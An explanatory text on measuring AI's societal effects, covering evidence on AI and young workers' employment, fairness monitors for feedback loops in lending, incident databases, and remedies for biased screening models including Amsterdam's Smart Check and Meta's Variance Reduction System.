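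When everyone gets a system at once, the assessor can use an interrupted time series, which projects the earlier trend forward and compares the projection with what happened. If 70% of young people have jobs and the rate has been falling by 0.1 points a month, the projection for a year later is 68.8%. If the actual rate is then 67.3%, the gap is 1.5 points. But this gap includes the effect of everything else that changed during the year. For ChatGPT, that would include higher interest rates.

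### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Employment has better data than most societal effects, and the fastest figures come from employers. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the job cuts that US employers announce each month. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) gives a total of 75,321 for November 2026, up 71% from October. Employers attributed 20,992 of these cuts to AI, more than 16 times as many as in October, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (CFi.CN, 2026), a Chinese news report on the same count. From January to November, they attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, or 21% of all announced cuts. The earlier *Challenger Report* (Challenger, Gray & Christmas, 2025) gives 54,694 cuts attributed to AI for the same months of 2025.

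These figures imply that AI's share of announced cuts rose from under 3% in October to 28% in November. Employers' use of AI can't have changed that much in a month, so most of the jump must reflect when companies made their announcements and what reasons they gave. Some of the jobs may not disappear for years. Procter & Gamble, for example, said in November that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) quotes a Challenger executive as saying that consumer goods makers and insurers, as well as technology companies, were now citing AI.

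An employer's stated reason for job cuts may also be wrong. The employer may prefer to tell investors about automation rather than weak sales, or may avoid mentioning AI for fear of bad publicity. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) includes advice that an employer's plan should name the work that AI changes. An assessor could give more weight to announcements that name this work.

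The official jobs report is almost as fast but gives no reasons for job losses. Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reported the November figures on 4 December. Economists had expected employers to add 90,000 jobs, but there was a net loss of 6,000, while unemployment fell to 4%. Because the net figure combines jobs added and jobs cut, it cannot be used to confirm or refute the 20,992.

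Neither source counts the people whom a firm would have hired without AI.

### What payroll records show

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) is the leading study of that group. It uses records from ADP, which runs payroll for over 26 million US workers. The researchers followed a fixed set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could plausibly do.

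Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with the others (1 − 89/110). In data to July 2025, this shortfall was 15%. Earlier versions of the study led with an adjusted estimate of 13%, so comparing that figure with the new 19% would exaggerate how much the gap has grown.

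Older workers in exposed occupations had no comparable shortfall, and the researchers found no widespread job losses. The young workers are too few to affect the totals much. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which updates the main results on a public dashboard, workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of the jobs in its sample in November 2022. More than half of them were in the two most exposed groups, so an 11% fall among young workers in those groups is only about 0.5% of all jobs. The study is therefore consistent with Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, which described a broadly stable labour market 33 months after ChatGPT's release.

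The gap came from reduced hiring. Young workers in exposed occupations didn't become more likely to leave or lose their jobs, which helps explain why layoff announcements are a poor measure of the gap.

The dashboard also compares men and women. Since November 2022, employment in the most exposed occupations has shrunk by 4.5% a year for young women and 2.5% for young men. But young women also did worse in the least exposed occupations, where their employment grew by 1.3% a year and young men's by 2.7%. The gap is thus 2.0 percentage points in the most exposed occupations and 1.4 in the least exposed, so only 0.6 points are associated with exposure. It matters more that 65% of the women work in the two most exposed groups, compared with 51% of the men.

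### What AI usage data add

An occupation may be exposed to AI even if nobody uses AI in it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore also used the Anthropic Economic Index, which sorts conversations with Claude by work task and by whether the user hands the task over or works on it with Claude. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 grew about 10 percentage points less in occupations where handing tasks over was one standard deviation more common, which is a typical difference between occupations. The link weakened steadily with age and almost vanished for workers over 50. How often users worked with Claude on tasks had no clear link with young people's employment.

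This pattern is the study's best evidence that AI is part of the cause, because interest rates or the pandemic would not obviously produce it. But usage data alone can't establish the cause. They show what people ask Claude to do, not whether an employer then hires fewer people, and they leave out every other company's AI.

### Critics of the payroll study

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and publish much of the evidence against an AI explanation themselves. Occupations exposed to AI boomed during the pandemic, then began to decline relative to others in mid-2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. They have fallen about 30 percentage points relative to others since that peak. Of that fall, 13 points reversed the boom, and the other 17 came after November 2022, when a return to normal should have stopped. Even so, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab attributes the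 declines before 2024 mostly to causes other than AI.

Adjusting for education changes the estimate more than adjusting for interest rates or remote work. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 points relative to the least exposed fifth, but only 9 points when the researchers compared occupations with similar shares of graduates. It isn't clear which figure is better. The adjustment removes a bias if something else hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, but it removes part of the effect of AI if AI mainly replaces what people learn at university.

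The ADP sample may not represent the country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and that smaller gap could have been zero. The two sources agreed closely for finance, information and professional services. They disagreed most about education, health and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau had changed how it weights the survey. Young people whom ADP's clients didn't hire may also have found work at firms outside the sample, which would be the same kind of spillover that misled the assessor in the towns.

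*No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a summary of the revision, adds that estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method.

Government employment records support the direction of the result. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, found that employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% over ten quarters in the most exposed combinations of industry and state. Tucker also found some earlier shifts in trend and estimated that interest rates could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline.

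Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the government's monthly household survey and reached a different conclusion in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*. Unemployment among recent graduates is nearly two percentage points higher from June to August than in the rest of the year, so they compared summer 2026 with earlier summers. They found no significant rise, either over time or relative to older graduates and young people without degrees.

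Both results could be correct. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a shop is missing from the exposed occupations in the payroll data, but isn't unemployed. Fairlie and Wu's baseline also covers the previous four years, when the payroll gap was already opening, so an effect that built up gradually would be harder to see.

A post in *Class of 2026* (2026), a series from the Economic Policy Institute think tank, argues that AI is unlikely to be driving the weakness because unemployment has risen for young graduates and non-graduates alike. But AI could also produce this pattern if it is pushing graduates into jobs that non-graduates would have had. Another post in the series offers a simpler explanation, a low hiring rate across the whole economy. That would hurt young people most because they need someone to hire them, but it doesn't explain why hiring fell further in occupations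 exposed to AI.

Surveys of employers point the other way again. Kentucky Chamber's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) describes a survey of nearly 1,500 executives and senior recruiters. Among employers that had at least explored AI, 46% said their entry-level hiring rose in 2025 and 13% said it fell. But these are shares of employers, so they don't show whether total hiring rose. If 46 firms each hired one more person and 13 larger ones each hired ten fewer, total hiring would fall by 84.

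Young people have probably lost ground in occupations exposed to AI at large US employers, and AI is probably part of the reason. The evidence doesn't show that AI has raised overall unemployment, and the size of its effect is still very uncertain.

The slower sources tend to have the detail that the faster ones lack.

| Source | Latest data | Available | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced job cuts | November 2026 | 3 December 2026 | People never hired |
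| Official jobs report | November 2026 | 4 December 2026 | The reason for any change |
| Fairlie and Wu's unemployment study | August 2026 | September 2026 | Graduates who settled for other work |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues' payroll study | June 2026 | August 2026 | Firms outside the sample |
| AI usage data | Varies by release | Every three to six months | Whether anyone lost work |
| Tucker's hiring study | Mid-2025 | By May 2026 | Workers' occupations |
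| American Community Survey, as used in the payroll study | 2024 | By August 2026 | Everything since |

### Feedback loops

Attribution becomes even harder when a system changes the population it later evaluates. If a bank lends to someone who defaults, that person's credit score falls, and the bank's model will rate them as riskier next time.

Suppose a bank makes 20 loans in each of two groups of 100 people. A repaid loan raises the borrower's score by one point and a default lowers it by one. In group A, 18 borrowers repay and 2 default, so the group's average score rises by 16/100, or 0.16. In group B, 8 repay and 12 default, so the average falls by 0.04. The bank lent to both groups at the same rate, so a monitor of selection rates would show an impact ratio of 1, but the gap in average scores has widened by 0.2 points.

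Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties*, built a monitor that tracks this gap. It can't simply average the scores of past applicants, because the earlier scores are out of date. Instead, it estimates each group's original average and then adds the changes since:

current average = average of (each applicant's score − the group's change up to that point) + the group's total change so far.

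Suppose the first three applicants from a group of ten people score 6, 5 and 7, and the first two repay. Each repayment raises the group's average by 0.1. Subtracting the changes that came before each score gives 6, 4.9 and 6.8, which average 5.9. Adding back the total change of 0.2 gives a current average of 6.1.

The monitor needs every applicant's score, every decision and every repayment, as well as the exact effect of each loan on the group's average. It doesn't need information about how the bank chooses borrowers or how likely they are to repay. It treats repayment as immediate, although real loans take years to repay. The most limiting assumption for attribution is that the group's average changes only through the loans the monitor records. If a factory closes and its workers miss payments to other lenders, their scores will fall without the monitor recording it, and its estimate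 of the gap will be wrong. Its guarantee is also only pointwise, so someone who watches it continuously should expect some wrong intervals.

In simulations, the monitor's estimates matched the true gap, and each update took about three microseconds. A bank that only maximised its own reward ended up with a fairer distribution of scores than one that followed equal opportunity, giving eligible applicants in both groups the same chance of a loan. That result comes from one invented population, so it is no reason to drop equal opportunity, but it shows that a rule can look fair in each decision and still widen a gap over time.

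FairSense, a tool that She, Biswas and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University introduced in 2025, looks for such loops by simulating many random futures for each version of a system. It then tests which design choices and outside conditions most affect long-term fairness. The researchers applied it to lending, opioid risk scores and predictive policing. A lender could use it to compare cut-offs before making any loans, which no monitor can do. But the lender has to specify how people will respond to its decisions. If it assumes that rejected applicants always reapply when many actually give up, the simulated futures will be wrong, however many it runs. The lender could use simulation to choose a policy, and then a monitor to check whether the real gap follows the forecast.

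### Incident databases as early warning

Incident databases collect reports of harm from AI, often from the news. The OECD runs a monitor that uses AI to summarise and classify news articles. Its entry on the pymetrics study, OECD's *Study Finds Racial Bias in AI Hiring Algorithms*, dates from May 2026, when the findings came out. The models made the decisions in the study between December 2018 and December 2022, so the entry appeared more than three years after the last of them.

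Like Stanford HAI's, the entry's AI-written summary misreports a share of applications as a share of applicants. It also says these applicants "faced adverse outcomes", although the models recommended some of them. Anyone using a number from such a database should check it against the original study.

Counts of reports are not rates of harm, because they also depend on how many people use AI and how often anyone reports a problem:

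expected reports = number of uses × share that cause harm × share of harms reported.

Suppose people use a system a million times in a year, one use in 10,000 causes harm, and 5% of harms reach the database, producing five reports. If use triples the next year, the rate of harm halves, and journalists' coverage brings 10% of harms into the database, there will be 15 reports. The number of reports would triple although each use had become safer. A single entry can also represent one wrongful arrest or, as with pymetrics, millions of applications.

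These databases are more useful for finding kinds of harm that an assessor hasn't considered. An employer that read the pymetrics entry in May 2026 could have checked each of its own positions that week, whether or not the entry showed how common the problem was.

### What can be tracked, and how often

An organisation can track its own system's selection rates every week, and a chatbot company can do the same for its estimated share of harmful conversations. Announced layoffs and new incident reports also arrive quickly enough to count weekly, though neither measures harm reliably. Data on young people's employment by occupation are available monthly at best, usually some weeks late.

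Yearly measurement is more realistic for effects that build slowly or require records from several organisations, such as widening gaps in credit scores and repeated rejection of the same applicants by one hiring vendor. National surveys that can be used to check a payroll sample may take longer than a year.

Some of the most serious effects have no agreed measure. They include people no longer applying for jobs because they expect software to reject them, young workers never learning skills because nobody hires them, and officials becoming less answerable for their decisions because they rely on a system they can't assess. A city could still check for the last effect by asking a random sample of its officials each year to explain ten recent decisions without the software's help, and having a lawyer judge the answers. If the share of adequate explanations fell from 80% to 50%, the city would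 have reason to investigate, even without a standard for what the share should be.

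## Responding to a disparity and checking that the remedy works

The employer in the example can change its own screening model, although no single organisation can reverse a fall in young people's employment. Suppose the employer's monitor raises an alarm after four weeks in which the model recommended 60% of group A and 45% of group B.

### The first days after an alarm

The employer should take these steps:

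1. Check the data. Look for duplicate records, test applications that nobody removed, and applicants whose group went missing when the software joined the two files.
2. Limit the harm. Hold unsent rejections while the jobs are still open.
3. Locate the gap by position, model version and stage of recruitment.
4. Judge whether something relevant to the job justifies it.
5. Choose a remedy.
6. Test the remedy on applicants whose data played no part in choosing it.
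7. Keep monitoring, with a new window that starts on the day of the change.

Limiting harm comes before finding the cause because the investigation may take weeks, and a late rejection costs an applicant little.

Suppose the employer finds equal rates in three of its five positions. In the other two, the model recommends 60% of group A but 22.5% of group B, and the disparity began when the vendor released a version that gives more weight to unbroken employment. The employer needs to know whether unbroken employment predicts good work in those two jobs. It could compare the performance of past hires with and without career gaps, or interview some rejected applicants chosen at random. If career gaps don't predict performance, the vendor should remove them from the model. Even if they do, a short work sample might predict it as well with a smaller disparity.

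### Suspending the model and helping rejected applicants

The employer should suspend the model at once if the harm is severe and hard to reverse, or if the employer can neither find the cause nor protect applicants in the meantime. It can limit the suspension to the two affected positions, which draw 200 applications a week. Recruiters could read those in about 17 hours at five minutes each. The employer should measure the recruiters' selection rates too, because the recruiters may be no fairer than the model.

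Over the four weeks, 160 people from group B applied for the two positions and the model recommended 36. At group A's rate it would have recommended 96, about 60 more. The employer can't tell which of the 124 rejected applicants those 60 are. It should therefore have recruiters reread all the rejected applications for those positions, including 256 from group A, which would take about 32 hours. Rereading only group B's would itself treat people differently by group.

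Recruiters can reinstate good candidates whose jobs are still open, and the employer could offer the others money or an interview for the next vacancy. If one in 20 recommended applicants gets hired and each lost job cost $20,000 in pay, Group B lost about three jobs, or $60,000, which is about $480 for each of the 124. US courts have sometimes divided back pay this way when they couldn't tell who would have been hired. The employer should also tell people what happened, because most rejected applicants have no way to find out.

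### Comparing remedies

| Remedy | How it works | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the target or inputs | The model predicts something closer to the real goal, or stops using an irrelevant feature | New data and a new model | Other inputs act as proxies for the one removed |
| Reweight the training data | Some past cases count for more in training | Retraining | The balance doesn't hold for new applicants |
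| Search for a less discriminatory model | The vendor trains many equally accurate models and picks the one with the smallest gap | Computing and testing | The chosen model was partly lucky |
| Change thresholds | The employer moves the cut-off, for everyone or by group | Accuracy, or more applications to read | Separate cut-offs may be illegal |
| Correct decisions live | Software adjusts decisions to keep the gap within a limit | Worse decisions about some people | A person's result depends on when they apply |
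| Human review | Recruiters reread rejected applications | Staff time | Recruiters repeat the model's bias |

Correcting a wrong target, as in the health-cost algorithm and the US tax audits, should come first, because the other remedies leave the wrong target in place. But as Narla points out, an organisation that buys its model often can't change how the vendor trains it. The employer can itself apply the last three remedies in the table, but would need the vendor for most of the others.

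The search for a less discriminatory model works because many models can be about equally accurate. Suppose the vendor trains 50 versions that differ only in random choices during training, and their impact ratios range from 0.72 to 0.88. The vendor can pick the version with 0.88 and lose almost no accuracy. However, that version's ratio will probably be lower with new applicants, because some of its lead will be due to luck.

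Human review of rejected applications requires no change to the model. Across all five positions, the model rejects 215 applicants a week, and reviewing all their applications would take about 18 hours. Recruiters should not see the model's score or the applicant's group during the review, or they may simply confirm the model's decision.

### Can an employer set different thresholds for different groups?

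The most direct way to equalise selection rates is to give each group its own cut-off. If the model recommends everyone who scores at least 0.5, the employer could lower the cut-off for group B until 60% of its applicants pass.

In the US, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from adjusting employment test scores or using different cut-offs on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was responding to state employment agencies that had ranked job seekers' scores within their own racial group. The objection is that two people with the same score would get different decisions because of their group, which is disparate treatment. It is less settled whether a model that screens applications counts as an employment test, but an employer would be unwise to rely on that doubt.

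Equal scores may not mean equal ability. If group B applicants who score 0.43 do the job as well as group A applicants who score 0.5, a single cut-off of 0.5 rejects group B applicants who are as good as some it accepts from group A. The fault is in the score, so fixing the model is usually better than setting a different cut-off for each group.

Another reply is that designing a rule differs from making a decision about a person. An employer that picks the less discriminatory of two equally accurate models still applies one cut-off to everyone. Critics answer that choosing a rule for its racial results is also a decision based on race. The Office of Legal Counsel made this objection to New Haven's discarding of a promotion exam. In its 2009 ruling on that exam, the Supreme Court objected to throwing out the results after people had taken the test, but accepted that employers may consider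 beforehand how to design a test that is fair to everyone.

The 1991 ban doesn't list age or disability, and disability law often requires different treatment, such as extra time. EU law is also less strict about sex. The Court of Justice has rejected automatic preference for women over equally qualified men but allowed preferences that leave room to consider each candidate individually.

The employer can avoid the problem by lowering the cut-off for everyone. Suppose a cut-off of 0.45 lets through 70% of group A and 58% of group B. The impact ratio would rise from 0.75 to 0.83, though the gap between the groups would still be 12 percentage points. Recruiters would also have 53 more recommended applicants a week to consider.

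### A threshold remedy in eight evaluations

Group-specific thresholds are popular in research because they work on any finished model. Narla tested ThresholdOptimizer, a tool in the Fairlearn library that chooses a cut-off for each group. The eight evaluations covered areas such as criminal justice, lending and education. Each used two or three types of model, giving 21 combinations of model and dataset.

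With equal selection rates as its target, the tool narrowed the gap in 9 of the 14 combinations that started with a gap above 20 percentage points. It widened the gap in 3 of the 4 that started below 5 points, and narrowed it in 2 of the 3 that started in between.

Narla then checked the five failures among the 14. Four came from datasets with very small groups. The criminal justice test data, for example, contained seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and the measure compares the highest and lowest rates regardless of group size. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 test records, all four failures became improvements.

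In the fifth case, the tool had chosen its thresholds using the records used to train the model. The model, a random forest, had memorised those records almost perfectly, so the thresholds suited them better than new records and widened the gap from 23.5 points to 36.3. With thresholds chosen on records the model hadn't seen, the gap fell to 0.7 points. For the other types of model, thresholds chosen this way gave smaller improvements.

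These checks make the remedy look much more reliable for large gaps, though a reduced gap can still be too large. In the criminal justice data, gaps of 16 to 20 points remained even without the tiny groups. The count of 14 also overstates the evidence, because two evaluations used the same law school data. Counting those data once leaves 6 successes out of 11 or 7 out of 12, before the checks are applied.

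The evidence of harm to nearly fair models is weaker. The three gaps that widened grew by 0.1, 1.1 and 2.2 points, and a gap that starts at half a point has almost no room to fall. Two of the three were between types of business receiving farm loans, such as partnerships and corporations, and business type isn't a protected attribute. The result is a good reason to measure the gap before applying a remedy, but it doesn't establish that thresholds do harm whenever the gap is below 5 points.

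A good ratio can also hide worse treatment of everyone. In data on consumer loans, one model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. The tool brought the ratio to 0.97, but the model now predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in all four quarters, up from under 4%. Only 20% actually defaulted. The fairness remedy may not have caused all of the increase in predicted defaults, because the tool also changed the kind of accuracy the thresholds were meant to maximise. Narla didn't separate the two effects.

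Narla also used CUSUM to monitor the models after the remedy, but with simulated drift that moved each model's gap 60% of the way back towards its original size. The monitor flagged nine models almost immediately because the remedy had never brought their gaps below 10 points. It flagged five more models after seven or eight steps of drift, and never flagged the other seven. Narla assumed the size of each relapse, so the test can't show how often remedies wear off in real use.

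### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In Amsterdam's welfare model, Smart Check, a remedy seemed to work and then failed. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants and find problems in a larger share of those it investigated. It trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. More than half were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they screened. The city admitted that the label was open to subjective interpretation.

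The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts rechecked the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants who didn't warrant investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
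| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged. But the third measure matters more for people who had done nothing to warrant investigation, and by that measure the non-Dutch applicants among them were 70% more likely to be flagged. By the last measure, Dutch applicants fared worse, since flags on them were more likely to be wrong.

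The model was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city tried to correct only the bias by nationality, by reweighting the training data. Suppose 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants in the data have the label "investigation worthy". A standard method would give these weights:

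| | Investigation worthy | Not investigation worthy |
|---|---|---|
| Western | 40 cases × 1.25 = 50 | 60 cases × 0.83 = 50 |
| Non-Western | 60 cases × 0.83 = 50 | 40 cases × 1.25 = 50 |

The model then learns from data in which nationality and the label have no overall connection. Amsterdam moved its weights in the same directions, after which the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants.

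Other gaps grew. Full-time parents were already more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and that difference increased. The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong also increased. As with COMPAS, groups can't be equal on every measure, but a more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports slightly overstates the problem when it describes such trade-offs as mathematically guaranteed. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that reweighting by nationality wouldn't guarantee fairness to narrower groups, such as migrant women.

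In the live pilot, the model scored nearly 1,600 applications. It now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It flagged more people than the city had intended and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding cases that warranted investigation. A lower share of problem cases in real life than in the training data could explain the excess flags, but not why the bias changed direction. A higher cut-off could have reduced the number of flags.

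Chance may explain part of the gap between men and women. If half of the 1,600 applicants were men and half were women, a 22% difference would be statistically significant only if the model wrongly flagged at least about a fifth of all applicants. The original model's rate was lower than that, but the pilot flagged too many people, so the rate may have risen. A second trial on new applications, without consequences for the applicants, could have tested the reweighted model before it affected anyone.

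Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later told the council that continuing with such a biased algorithm would have been very hard to justify. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

Stopping was reasonable, since the model was neither clearly fairer nor more effective than caseworkers. But the city returned to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. It promised a report on their biases and, as of June 2025, had postponed it several times. The model's entry in the city's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, gives its status as "Out of use". The entry was last changed in September 2025, but it still lists more equal treatment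 among the model's advantages and doesn't report the pilot's results.

### Correcting decisions while a system runs

Live correction adjusts decisions as the system makes them, whereas Amsterdam changed its model and then waited for results. Cano and colleagues call the software that does this an enforcer, or shield. It tracks a fairness measure and overrides decisions to keep the measure within a target range.

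One simple enforcer accepts the next person if the acceptance rate so far is at or below the target, and rejects them otherwise. This keeps the rate close to the target but ignores everything about the people involved. An employer that applied it to each group with the same target would have nearly equal selection rates, but would hire without considering applicants' qualifications.

Better enforcers intervene only when necessary and assign a penalty to each override. They still can't correct a long record quickly, because after 100 decisions, one more can move the average by less than a percentage point. If the model has recommended 45 of 100 group B applicants, an enforcer with a target rate of 60% would have to recommend the next 38 in a row, whatever their qualifications. The existing methods that minimise this penalty also assume that the underlying rates are known and constant. In hiring,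 such overrides would raise the same legal objection as separate thresholds.

### Meta's Variance Reduction System

Meta has used live correction on a much larger scale. In June 2022 the US Justice Department alleged that Meta's system for delivering housing advertisements discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics. Meta denied wrongdoing but settled the same month. The department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) required Meta to pay $115,054 and, once the two sides had agreed on targets, to run a Variance Reduction System (VRS).

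VRS compares the people who see an advertisement with those who could have seen it. The comparison uses impressions, meaning each time someone sees an advertisement:

variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |group's share of eligible impressions − group's share of this advertisement's impressions|.

The eligible impressions are all the advertisements that Meta showed to the target audience in the past 30 days. If women received 55% of those impressions but 65% of the impressions of one housing advertisement, the variance is ½ × (10 + 10), or 10%. Meta takes users' sex from their profiles and estimates race from surnames and locations. *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023) explains that Meta adds noise to protect individuals' privacy and keeps measuring throughout a campaign.

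To change who sees an advertisement, VRS changes Meta's bids for the advertiser. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that decides which advertisement a user sees:

total value = bid × estimated chance that the user responds + quality score.

Suppose the bid is 2, the chance is 3% and the quality score is 0.01, for a total of 0.07. A rival advertisement with a total of 0.08 would win. If VRS multiplies the bid by 1.5, the total rises to 0.10 and the housing advertisement wins. The part of VRS that chooses the adjustment doesn't receive the user's race or sex. It uses a numerical summary of the user and the latest variance to predict which change will bring the audience closer to the target.

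The settlement set targets for the share of housing advertisements with low variance. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) reports the outside reviewer's results for May to August 2024. These are for advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions:

| Variance no higher than | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, by sex | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| 5%, by sex | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| 10%, by estimated race | 81.0% | 85.5% |
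| 5%, by estimated race | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta also met the slightly lower targets for advertisements with at least 300 impressions. In late 2023 it had met two of those targets, both for estimated race, by smaller margins, with 81.3% against a target of 80.1% and 58.8% against 56.8%.

Guidehouse's results matched Meta's exactly, but Guidehouse calculated them from totals that Meta supplied and bought no test advertisements of its own. It also tested Meta's method on artificial data and found that the results were sensitive to how confident Meta had to be before assigning someone a race. It considered the threshold Meta chose reasonable. Meta pays Guidehouse, although the Justice Department had to consent to the appointment.

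Imana and colleagues bought 36 pairs of identical advertisements, for products such as golf and hair care, and declared one of each pair as housing to turn VRS on. In all 18 relevant pairs, variance by race was above 10% for the advertisement without VRS and below 10% for the one with it. The researchers couldn't see Meta's eligible audience, so they estimated it from the average audience of the advertisements with VRS. Those advertisements would naturally resemble their own average, which probably makes VRS look somewhat better than it is.

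VRS also reduced the number of people reached by 9.8% on average and raised the cost of reaching each person by 12%. In four of six pairs for a hair product, fewer people saw the advertisement in both of the groups compared. Reducing a disparity this way in housing advertisements would not help anyone find a home. The researchers also tried splitting the advertiser's budget, which reached more people in every group at a lower cost than VRS, so the loss of reach seems avoidable.

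The targets also have gaps. They compare impressions, so an advertisement that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times counts as equally delivered to men and women. Every advertisement above the minimum size also counts the same, however many people see it. Using data on political advertisements, Imana and colleagues calculated that leaving out the largest 19% of advertisements, as one of the race targets would allow, could exclude 79% of impressions. They didn't find that Meta had done this.

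Meta extended its Variance Reduction System (VRS) to US job and credit advertisements in October 2023, without agreed targets. When researchers labelled an advertisement for a hair product as a job or credit advertisement, 55% to 60% of its audience was Black, compared with 60% to 65% without VRS and about 43% when they labelled it as a housing advertisement. The test covered only one product, shown to three audiences, but it suggests that VRS had less effect where no court order applied.

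The settlement's term ended on 27 June 2026, unless the parties or the court changed it. Until then, Meta had to explain any missed target and how it would fix the problem, and two misses in a row could have sent the case back to court. The U.S. Department of Justice's page on the case was last updated in January 2025 and lists no review of any period after August 2024. It is therefore unclear whether Meta still runs VRS or how well it has worked since then.

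### Checking that a remedy worked

The gap measured at the time of an alarm tends to overstate the true gap, so the measured gap will often shrink afterwards even if the remedy does nothing. To check whether the remedy works, the employer can run the old and new models on the same new applications, without acting on the old model's results. Any difference between their results then comes from the models, not from a change in who applied.

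The employer also needs enough applicants to tell whether the remedy works. Suppose the new model's true recommendation rate is 60% for both groups in the two affected positions. After one week, the 95% interval for the gap would be about plus or minus 17 percentage points. It would take about 12 weeks to narrow to plus or minus 5. During that time, the employer should report that it hasn't yet confirmed that the remedy works, and recruiters should keep rereading applications near the cut-off.

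Before the test starts, the employer should write down which results would make it withdraw the new model. These should include a fall in the number of people recommended from either group, a new gap by sex, age or disability, and a gap that reappears after the recruiters' decisions. The employer should also keep the old model's version number and settings so that it can compare the two models again if the vendor releases another update.
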